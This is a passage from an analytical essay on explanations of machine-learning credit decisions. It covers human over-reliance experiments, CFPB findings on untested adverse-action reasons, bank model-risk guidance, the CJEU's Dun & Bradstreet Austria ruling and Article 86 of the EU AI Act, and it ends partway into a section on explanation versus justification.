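Many experiments can't distinguish between reviewers misreading accurate explanations and believing inaccurate ones. When people shown LIME highlights accepted more wrong advice on beer reviews, either may have happened. Researchers would need to show faithful and deliberately unfaithful explanations for both right and wrong recommendations, and compare all four combinations. Reviewers who use explanations well should accept fewer wrong recommendations when the explanations are faithful. If faithfulness makes no difference, they are responding to the mere presence of an explanation.

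### Months with the same model

Most of the experiments were short. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews and 16 on the logic questions. The credit experiment used five fictional applicants, and the clinicians saw six predictions. A loan reviewer, who may use one system every working day for a year, might learn which kinds of file it gets wrong, as people seem to have done with the book reviews, or might stop reading the explanations by the second week. A 15-minute session can't show which is more likely.

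Mistakes are also far more common in experiments than they should be at a lender. The model was wrong about 8 of the 50 beer reviews and 3 of the 5 credit applicants, because researchers need enough errors to count. If a lender's model is wrong about one file in 50, its reviewer can agree with every decision for days and rarely be mistaken. The habit of agreeing may then be hard to break when the model wrongly refuses someone.

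A loan reviewer would also get less feedback than the participants who judged beer reviews, who learned the right answer after each one. He may eventually hear that an approved borrower has defaulted, but he will never hear that a refused applicant would have repaid. Experience can therefore make him more careful about approvals while leaving him just as ready to accept wrong refusals. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study similarly said they could not judge the results without feedback on their own performance and the model's.

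Reviewers at work may check more or less carefully than people did in the experiments. People checked more carefully in the mazes when correct answers paid more, and a real refusal matters more than a maze. But each check takes time that a reviewer needs to meet a daily quota, and his manager may question overturned decisions more often than accepted ones.

A lender could measure all this by adding fictional applications with known errors to its reviewers' normal work for several months. It would show explanations to a random half of the reviewers and record over-reliance and under-reliance separately for each month. The lender would need nearly 400 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% over-reliance at the 5% significance level. It would need more if some reviewers are consistently more careful than others.

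## What financial supervisors have found and now accept

Lenders have little reason to publish tests of their own explanations, so outsiders learn about them mainly from financial supervisors, who can demand a lender's models, data and letters to customers. The most detailed public account comes from the United States. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, published findings from examinations of credit card and car loan companies, some of which used scoring models built with machine learning.

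### Reasons that lenders had not tested

A US lender that refuses an applicant must give her an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons in writing or tells her how to get them. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), some car lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs, many of them unusual in credit scoring. Picking a few reasons from so many inputs takes a separate procedure. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure their procedures met the legal requirements, and had not validated that the reasons they produced were accurate.

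The examiners told the lenders to test their methods. The lenders then changed their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the findings were published.

The examiners found that the lenders had no evidence of whether the reasons in their letters were correct. They did not report that any reason was wrong. A lender with excellent SHAP values would have received the same criticism if it had never tested them. The lack of evidence still matters because Blattner and colleagues found that some tools were good and others were no better than chance, and a lender that hasn't tested its own doesn't know which kind it has.

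The examiners did not publish a pass mark for validation. One option is to use the tests from Blattner and colleagues, which a lender can run on its own model and refusals.

### From a list of scores to a letter

A lender has to make several more choices to turn even perfect SHAP values into reasons that an applicant can read, and each choice can introduce an error. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, covers most of these choices.

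The lender first has to establish which part of its process led to the refusal. Many lenders combine a score with fixed rules and a human review, and the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must be the things the officer reviewed, even if the score also used them. If her score falls in a grey area and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender refuses her under a rule that excludes everyone who has declared bankruptcy, the letter must mention the bankruptcy. SHAP values for the score would be the wrong source of reasons for a refusal based only on a rule or an officer's review.

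The lender next chooses a baseline against which to compare her points on each factor. The commentary accepts either the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender adds up points for six inputs and refuses anyone with fewer than 180. The applicant in the table has 120.

| Input | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
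|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 34 | 14 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 30 | 12 | 40 | 22 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 35 | 10 | 36 | 11 |
| Income | 30 | 39 | 9 | 50 | 20 |
| Payments 30 days late | 12 | 20 | 8 | 21 | 9 |
| Payments 60 days late | 15 | 23 | 8 | 23 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 181 | 61 | 205 | 85 |

The commentary does not require a particular number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. With either baseline, the four largest shortfalls are in card balances, length of history, recent applications and income, so a letter based on this ranking would not mention late payments. Yet the two late-payment inputs together lower her score by 16 points relative to people just above the pass mark, more than any other input does. The lender would therefore leave out a principal reason, which the commentary forbids, only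 because its data records late payments in two columns.

Grouping the late payments fixes that, but her main reasons then depend on the baseline. Compared with people just above the pass mark, her four main reasons are late payments, card balances, length of history and recent applications. Compared with all applicants, they are length of history, income, late payments and card balances. Only the letter based on all applicants mentions her income, and the commentary permits both letters.

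Groups can also be too broad. If the lender put everything except income under "credit record", that heading would account for 52 of the 61 points, and she would learn almost nothing from it.

The official baselines assume a scorecard like this one, with separate points for each factor. If a model's score is a sum of separate terms, SHAP reproduces either column of shortfalls exactly, depending on whether it draws substitute values from all applicants or from those just above the pass mark. A model whose inputs interact has no separate points to compare. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but doesn't explain how to judge similarity when neither applies directly to the model.

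The baseline affects SHAP values for such models too. In the two-input loan model, comparing the refused applicant with everyone gave +20 for her stable income and −20 for her missed payment. Comparing her only with the people the model approves gives zero for her income and −50 for her missed payment. The second comparison is closer to what she wants to know, because it explains the gap between her and the people who got loans.

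The ranking can be wrong if the tool ignores signs, or if sampling error reorders inputs with similar values. When the late payments are grouped and the comparison is with people just above the pass mark, recent applications rank fourth, one point ahead of income, so a small error could change the letter.

Finally, someone has to turn the names of a model's inputs into reasons an applicant can read. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A lender must name the age of a car if it was a real reason, even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. An accurate letter can therefore leave her guessing. If the reason is "number of credit cards", she may not know whether she has too many or too few.

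The CFPB (2023) stated in a circular that lenders using complex models cannot rely on the checklist of stock reasons in its sample forms when those reasons do not accurately identify the real ones. Lenders also cannot meet their duty to give reasons for a refusal just by copying the key factors that come with a credit bureau's score, although a separate law requires them to disclose those factors.

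None of these rules guarantees a loan to an applicant who acts on the reasons. If the applicant in the table matched people just above the pass mark on late payments, card balances, length of history and recent applications, she would have 172 points, and the lender would refuse her again.

A lender that tests only its SHAP values will miss errors in the later steps. A better test starts from the finished letter. A reviewer takes each printed reason, identifies the inputs behind it, improves them in the applicant's file and runs the model again. To test the wording, a second person who has seen only the letter could try to work out which inputs it refers to.

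### Disparities that examiners found without explanations

At the credit card companies, examiners compared outcomes statistically to see whether the models led to worse results for some racial and ethnic groups. They found that Black and Hispanic applicants did disproportionately badly in approvals and pricing compared with white applicants. Some scoring models contributed to disparities in several card products, particularly for Black applicants.

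The examiners then built alternative models with open-source software that automatically searches for less discriminatory versions. They kept the lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm the same. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves, document the business need that each model served, and record how the alternatives affected accuracy.

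In their published account of this work, the examiners don't mention SHAP or any other explanation method. They could show that a similar model could treat groups more evenly without knowing why the original model scored people as it did. Blattner and colleagues also had more success reducing disparities with automated searches than with explanations. The drawback is that this approach requires access that applicants and consumer groups don't have. Examiners could retrain a lender's model because the law lets them demand what they need.

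When examiners reviewed the inputs to the car lenders' models, they found that some lenders had identified the inputs most predictive of protected characteristics such as race and kept them without evidence of a clear business reason. These lenders kept any input that appeared to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much. They also had no adequate process for reviewing inputs for discrimination risks before choosing them. An explanation of the finished model might have shown which inputs affected scores, but the lenders would still have had to decide whether a small gain in accuracy justified keeping an input closely related to race.

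The best-known American investigation of a credit algorithm also relied on outcomes. In November 2019, customers complained on social media that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women much lower credit limits than their husbands. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes.

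The investigators also looked into individual complaints, and the bank could identify reasons for those decisions, such as credit scores, debts and income. Couples who share their finances often have different credit histories, and this accounted for differences that had looked like discrimination to the customers. These reasons could explain why one woman's limit was lower than her husband's, but the investigators needed data on many applicants to find out whether women in general did worse than similar men. That comparison depends on which characteristics are used to decide who is similar. If women have shorter credit histories for reasons unrelated to how reliably they repay, a comparison that adjusts for credit history will not reveal the resulting gap.

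### What has changed since the examinations

The CFPB set out its view of complex models in two circulars, the one on sample forms and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Under the 2022 circular, lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, and a lender using post-hoc explanations had to be able to validate their accuracy. The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*.

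The duty to give accurate reasons did not depend on the circulars. The official commentary requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and makes no exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have the Bureau's explicit statement about validating post-hoc methods, but a lender that has never tested its method will still struggle to show that its reasons are accurate if an applicant or regulator challenges them.

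*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, describes a later CFPB circular, numbered 2026-03 and dated 5 May 2026, that requires lenders using machine learning to give specific and accurate reasons. The circular's existence is unconfirmed. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, a summary of the Bureau's work, lists rules issued on 22 April and 1 May 2026 under recent actions but no new circular, though the list may be incomplete. Liput's description closely matches the circular of May 2022, so the number and date may be mistakes. Lenders should rely on the regulation and its commentary unless they can find the original document.

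The law on disparities has changed much more. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral policy disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability, known as disparate impact.

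Intentional discrimination by lenders remains illegal. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule still forbids lenders to design or apply neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for protected characteristics in order to favour or disadvantage people. State laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact.

Fair housing groups and two companies challenged the rule in court in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask for an order suspending the rule while the case continues, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October.

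These changes leave in force the requirement behind one of the two main findings of the 2025 examinations, the criticism of car lenders' notices. The credit card findings relied on unequal outcomes and the existence of fairer alternatives, which no longer establish a violation of the Act under the current regulation. An examiner would now need evidence of intent, and explanations are poor evidence of that. A large SHAP value for an input closely related to race shows that the input affected the score, but not why the lender chose it. Emails, design documents and records of rejected alternatives would usually be more useful. The car lenders' habit of keeping inputs closely related to race without a documented reason would raise questions in an investigation, but it could reflect carelessness rather than intent.

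### How much explanation supervisors ask for

Supervisors also care about whether a bank understands its own models, because a model failure can cost the bank a lot of money. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, sets out the current American approach. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

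SR 26-2 gives explanation methods a modest role. A bank should assess whether a model's design is sound. For some models it can do this by examining the underlying theory, but for others the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. The agencies don't define interpretability measures or state how accurate they should be. Separately, banks should compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

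The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing, so a bank has to work out its own controls for a large language model that scores loan applications.

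Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss in more detail what to do when explanations fall short. Their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, lists five limitations of current methods. Explanations may misrepresent the model, change drastically after small changes to the data, fail to hold for other cases, or look plausible when they are misleading, and there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. The Bank of England staff experiment is only partial evidence that explanations can misrepresent the model, because it tested models and explanations together.

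Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that strict rules on explanation demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. This is because supervisors usually ask for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and complexity is one of the things that makes a model risky.

Their first proposal is to make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs under a variety of conditions. Their second proposal is more controversial. Supervisors could allow a model that doesn't fully meet their standards of explanation if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models, the shortfall in explanation is limited, and the bank adds safeguards. These could include frequent tests of whether outputs are stable, continuous monitoring, better control of data, human oversight, and automatic cut-offs that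 stop the model in extreme conditions.

The argument for such waivers is that a ban also does harm. A bank that cannot use its best model may misjudge risks, refuse people who would have repaid and lend to others who struggle to repay. If a complex model is much more accurate, the bank's customers could be better off overall even though nobody can explain the model well.

This argument is strongest where the supervisor can limit the damage without understanding the model, as with bank capital. Supervisors require banks to hold capital against possible losses, and some banks calculate part of the requirement with their own models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter floor on the capital requirement they produce. With a floor, a bank must hold a minimum amount of capital even if its model badly underestimates a risk.

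A refused applicant has no such floor. Stability tests can detect a model that behaves erratically, but not one that makes the same mistake every time. Monitoring cannot reveal which refusals were wrong, and human oversight failed to stop discrimination in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues. In the United States, a lender must give accurate reasons even if its model predicts better than the alternatives. Waivers are therefore easier to defend for a bank's internal risk calculations than for decisions about individual customers.

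Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest requiring several explanation methods for complex models, because one may not be informative enough. That could help if the bank uses each method to answer a different question, for example with a counterfactual for the applicant and a global summary for the supervisor. But if methods used to answer the same question disagree, the bank needs a rule for choosing among them, and should set it before seeing the results.

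The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) gives insurers a similar set of options in a July 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. An insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional models. It could require SHAP or LIME for complex models, as long as it recognises their limits. It could also choose a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools are inadequate.

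For highly complex systems that cannot be explained well enough, the IAIS recommends extra controls on data and human oversight, an approach similar to the waiver. The paper gives supervisors considerable room to decide when an insurer should give up a complex model and when safeguards are enough. Supervisors should also expect more technical detail than customers need.

An insurer can use a complex model as a challenger to its traditional pricing model at little risk to customers. The traditional model still sets the price, and staff can investigate any group of policies for which the two models give different results. An inaccurate explanation of the complex model's output wastes some staff time, but customers aren't given it as the reason for their price.

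### Models that banks buy from others

Many banks cannot inspect the models that matter most to them. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their latest survey of AI in British finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Jakubowski (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 86% in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

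Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. The figures are rough because about 100 firms completed the whole survey and their answers were self-reported. They may well make firms look better informed than they are, because a firm is unlikely to understate how well it understands its own systems.

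A bank that rents a model can usually submit files to it and compute SHAP values from its outputs, but cannot use methods that need the model's internals. It may also have to accept the supplier's explanations without knowing which baseline the supplier used or how it filled in missing inputs. Those settings can change the reasons given in a letter, as the loan model and the scorecard show.

Supervisors disagree about what a bank should do when it cannot fully inspect a model it has bought. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare several national guidelines. The American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on testing how outputs respond to inputs and on comparisons with other models. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate a bought model using the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and requires a bank to treat a supplier's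 model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand a bought model's design and performance and keep checking its results, even if the supplier withholds code and data.

Taken literally, the Emirati rule would exclude many of the most important systems in the British survey. The American and Japanese approaches are more practical, but direct tests can only answer the questions a bank thinks to ask. A bank could get some of the benefits of both approaches by buying a model for lending decisions only if the supplier agrees in the contract to disclose the baseline for its explanations, allow unlimited test queries and give notice of every update. These terms would let the bank check the reasons it sends to applicants without seeing the supplier's code.

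### What the published examinations leave out

The 2025 findings come from lenders the CFPB chose to examine, and the Bureau chose which findings to publish. Supervisors tend to look where they expect problems, so the findings cannot show how common untested reasons are across the industry. The scale is even harder to judge because the Bureau generally refers to "institutions" in the plural to protect their identity, even when a finding may concern only one.

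The examiners also left out details that would help other lenders learn from the case. They did not name the explanation methods or report the size of the disparities, how much accuracy the alternative models lost, or what share of the notices would have failed a test. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the car lenders used a good method without checking it or a bad one that gave thousands of people the wrong reasons.

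A lack of new findings would not be reassuring either, because examiners can only find problems at lenders they examine. Cooley reports that another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. Supervisors could make future reports much more informative, without identifying anyone, by publishing the number of lenders examined, the methods those lenders used to choose reasons, and the share of sampled letters in which changing the named inputs lowered the applicant's predicted risk.

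## What courts and laws require an explanation to contain

In the European Union, applicants can question a lender's reasons themselves, without waiting for an examiner to do it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The regulation doesn't define that phrase, and scholars disagreed for years about whether it amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that it does.

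### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, claiming trade secret protection. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

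That decision was final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, found that the company had done enough. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which also noticed that, according to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

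The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert wanted CK to have the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the exact bands within which different data were assigned the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

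In 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" must contain, and whether it must be enough for someone to contest the decision effectively. It also asked whether CK must be able to check that the information is true, and what should happen if it includes trade secrets or other people's data.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The judges relied mainly on the purpose of the right, which is to help people understand the reasons for an automated decision so that they can properly contest it, as the GDPR allows. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and must show the person which of her data the company used. A company cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complex.

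The expert's formula would not have been enough, because the judges held that neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible explanation. They also cited official guidelines that do not necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm.

For example, the two-input loan model's exact formula is 20 + 30A + 10B + 40AB, with a cut-off of 60. Few applicants could use this formula, but most would understand "We approve only people who have a stable income and no missed payments."

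The judges said the Vienna court could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if it told the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation but can cover more than one change. The refused loan applicant would learn that the lender would have approved her with a clean record, but would still have refused her without a stable income, or with both inputs changed. Together with her actual refusal, these three results cover every decision the loan model can make. They also distinguish it from the record-only model, which would have approved her in the third case. With 30 inputs, however, a lender would have to choose which changes to report, and the judgment contains no rule for choosing them.

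The Vienna court had warned that if people could not check an explanation, companies could send them false ones. The judges did not answer this directly, but discussed whether CK could check her personal data, which she can do under another part of the same article. If the Vienna court confirmed that the good score and the actual assessment differed, the company would have to explain how it had reached the actual result. The ruling therefore gives CK a right to a true explanation, but not to evidence that it is true.

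The expert's list of scores could have provided some of that evidence. Suppose the lender used the loan model but sent an explanation based on the record-only model. If the list included someone who, like the applicant's brother, had a clean record and no stable income, that person's score of 30 would show that the explanation described the wrong model, because the record-only model would have given a score of 70.

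### Trade secrets

A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. It must give the information it wants to protect to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a national law cannot settle in advance what authorities and courts must decide case by case.

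This procedure could also allow an authority that has the model to check an explanation. It can run the applicant's file through the model with the stated change and see whether the decision changes, even if the applicant never sees the model. But the ruling only requires the authority to decide how much the applicant may see, so the authority might never run that test.

The ruling settles the meaning of the GDPR for courts throughout the EU, but national courts still decide whether a particular explanation is good enough. In CK's case, that task went back to the Vienna court, more than five years after she had won a final decision about a €10 phone contract. Few people would persist that long, so the right will help people most where companies give proper explanations without a lawsuit.

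### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right to an explanation applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that an agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer actually weighs each file, however, the applicant may not have this right under the GDPR.

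Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can give people a right to an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, people significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The right covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), except safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, so the right covers loan applicants. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills gaps in the GDPR.

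It is unclear when applicants can start using this right. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. The text of the amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not change or postpone Article 86, so the article, read on its own, already applies.

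However, Article 86 depends on rules that do not apply yet. The amendments postponed the classification of Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They also postponed the supplier's duty to give the lender instructions for using the model. The lender may need those instructions to explain a decision.

Another amended provision, Article 111(2), supports the same reading. If a high-risk system is in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this means a private lender could introduce a scoring model in November 2027, never redesign it, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. An applicant refused today could rely on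 the general date of August 2026, but the case for December 2027 looks stronger, and her rights under the GDPR are the same whichever date applies.

### Testing the loan explanations against the law

The table compares four explanations of why the applicant was refused a loan against the two rights. The ratings are an interpretation of the legal texts, because the Court of Justice did not rule on SHAP or proxy models.

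| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP: +20 for stable income, −20 for the missed payment | Doubtful on its own, because it doesn't show why 50 points led to a refusal | Doubtful on its own, for the same reason, and it leaves out the model's role |
| Counterfactual: approval with a clean record | Possibly enough, if the lender also lists the data it used | Gives a main element of the decision but leaves out the model's role |
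| Linear proxy: 10 + 50A + 30B | Not enough, because the formula approves her | Not enough, for the same reason |
| Two-question tree: approval only with a stable income and a clean record | Probably enough | Probably enough, if the lender also describes the model's role |

None of these methods can describe the model's role in the decision, because they analyse the model and not the lender's procedure. The lender has to add whether the score determined the outcome, whether an officer could overrule it, and whether the officer considered anything besides the score.

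The linear proxy is wrong in the same way as the information CK received. A formula that leads to the opposite decision cannot reasonably count as "actually applied".

It is harder to decide whether an approximation can ever describe the procedure actually applied. Some simplification has to be acceptable, because the judges rejected the complete formula as an explanation. The two-question tree leaves out the points but gets every outcome right, so it is easy to defend as a statement of the principles behind the decisions. A LIME explanation is harder to judge. With the wider of the two neighbourhoods used earlier, LIME correctly predicts the applicant's refusal, but it estimates that a clean record would have added 37 points to her score, when it would have added 50. A letter based on LIME would be accurate if it only named the missed payment as a reason, but not if it quoted the 37 points.

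Even an accurate explanation may not show which procedure the lender applied, since the loan model and the record-only model produce the same SHAP values for the applicant. "Procedure" could mean the rule the lender applies to everyone, which neither a SHAP list nor a single counterfactual describes, or how the lender reached the result in her case, which either might describe. The judges' suggestion about changes in a person's data fits the second, less demanding meaning better. On that reading, an approximation is acceptable if all the information it gives the applicant about her own case is true of the real model. The lender can check this by running the model again.

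*An Uninterpretable Right*, written after the ruling, is more sceptical, arguing that counterfactuals do not bridge the gap between a statistical inference and a legitimate decision. The applicant can know that a clean record would have got her the loan and still not know whether one missed payment is a fair reason to refuse her. This is an objection to how much the right covers, and it gives the lender no reason to leave out the counterfactual. She could use it at once if the missed payment were an error in the records.

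### What legal experts make of the methods

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal experts about the output of explanation methods shortly before the ruling in CK's case. Some were sceptical and others optimistic, and the study could not conclude that any of the methods met the GDPR's requirements. Some of the experts may not have known enough about the technical properties of what they were judging.

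*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by their potential to comply with the Act. It matches properties of the methods, such as how faithful they are to the model and how robust they are to small changes, against requirements that a legal expert identified in the Act. These requirements include who must receive an explanation and whether it concerns one output or the whole system.

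Such a ranking could help a lender rule out unsuitable methods, but it can't show that a particular letter is correct. LIME would get a single rank even though its two explanations of the loan applicant's refusal put different inputs first.

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on explanation methods aims at technical measures rather than compliance with regulation. A method can do well on those measures and still produce an explanation an applicant cannot use. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that current methods serve developers and that their output is alien to people with no experience of machine learning.

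### When the lender chooses the explanation

In a dispute, the lender would usually prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a complex model's decision has no single true explanation, so the lender can choose among several defensible ones and produce explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest. The lender can do this through the ordinary choices involved in using an explanation method, without trying to deceive the method.

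With the six-input scorecard from the previous section, the choice of comparison group determined whether the letter mentioned income. A lender that suspected its income data were unreliable could choose the comparison that leaves income out, and the applicant would have no reason to look at the one entry that might win her case. She could still find an error by requesting a copy of her data, but only if she thought to check her income.

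A lender's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the lender did nothing wrong, but it can be strong evidence against the lender. If the lender's own counterfactual shows that a woman would have got the loan had she been a man, the lender can hardly object that the explanation is biased in her favour. Courts treat admissions similarly, giving more weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it.

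Hinns and colleagues favour fixing the rules beforehand, which would stop the lender from fitting the explanation to the dispute, although it could still choose settings that suit it in general. In a paper on credit scoring, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose treating explanations as a public good and creating an intermediary. If the intermediary had access to many applicants' explanations, it could notice that a lender never mentions income, which no single applicant could see. Consumer organisations may also have more reason to collect such evidence now because, according to A&O Shearman, they have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026.

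### The case for a usable account

Some lawyers and computer scientists would consider much of this too demanding. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by an interdisciplinary team, recommends holding AI systems, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. It warns that badly chosen demands for explanation could hamper useful systems without making anyone more accountable.

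On one view, a lender that uses a model owes the same kind of explanation as a human loan officer, who has to give the reasons that mattered in enough detail for someone to challenge them. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, since an officer can't describe everything that happened in her brain when she refused an applicant, and no court would ask her to. It would then not matter that SHAP values fail to identify the model, because an officer's reasons don't reveal how she would decide every other case either.

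This is a good argument against requiring complete explanations, and the ruling in CK's case is largely consistent with it. But the argument doesn't justify inaccurate ones. A court would not accept a reason that had played no part in an officer's decision just because it was easy to understand.

A right to have a few follow-up questions answered would often help an applicant more than a longer letter, and it would give the lender less control over what the applicant learns. In a hearing, the applicant's lawyer can ask a human loan officer whether she would have approved the loan if the missed payment had been six months older. A letter doesn't allow such questions, but the lender can answer one in seconds by rerunning the model with the date changed, and the answer will usually be more reliable than the officer's.

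### How accurate is accurate enough?

The GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act set no minimum fidelity for an explanation. They also don't specify which people SHAP should use for comparison, how wide LIME's neighbourhood should be, or how many inputs a letter should name. Phrases such as "actually applied" and "main elements" rule out a linear proxy that approves an applicant the model refused, but they don't determine which explanation to give when two accurate ones name different reasons.

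Specialists don't have settled answers that a judge could adopt. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of researchers and practitioners in which 23.5% had trouble knowing which explanation method to choose and 26.5% found it unclear how to set the method's parameters. Technical standards under the AI Act could eventually fill some of these gaps, but the EU gave their delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

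A court can settle a single case by appointing an expert, as the Vienna court did. The expert can change the named inputs in the applicant's file, run the model again and report whether the decision changes. A claim about all applicants, such as "we approve only people with a stable income and no missed payments", needs a direct test on a random sample of files, which puts an upper bound on the share of exceptions. Statistics can't determine how low that bound should be for a rule that decides who gets a loan, and legislators have not set a limit.

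## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

An accurate explanation can still leave a refused applicant with a good complaint. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan secured on her house, and tells her that it did so because of her postcode and would have approved the same application from across the river. The lender resubmits her file with the other postcode and the decision changes, so the explanation is true. She now knows why the lender refused her, but not whether a postcode is an acceptable reason to refuse anyone.

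An explanation identifies what produced an output, while a justification gives reasons the output was right, fair or lawful. A justification needs a standard from outside the model. For a loan decision, that could be whether the applicant would have repaid, what the lender's policy promises or what the law forbids. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. This may be why explanation and justification are so easily confused.

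### A bad reason and an unexplained good decision

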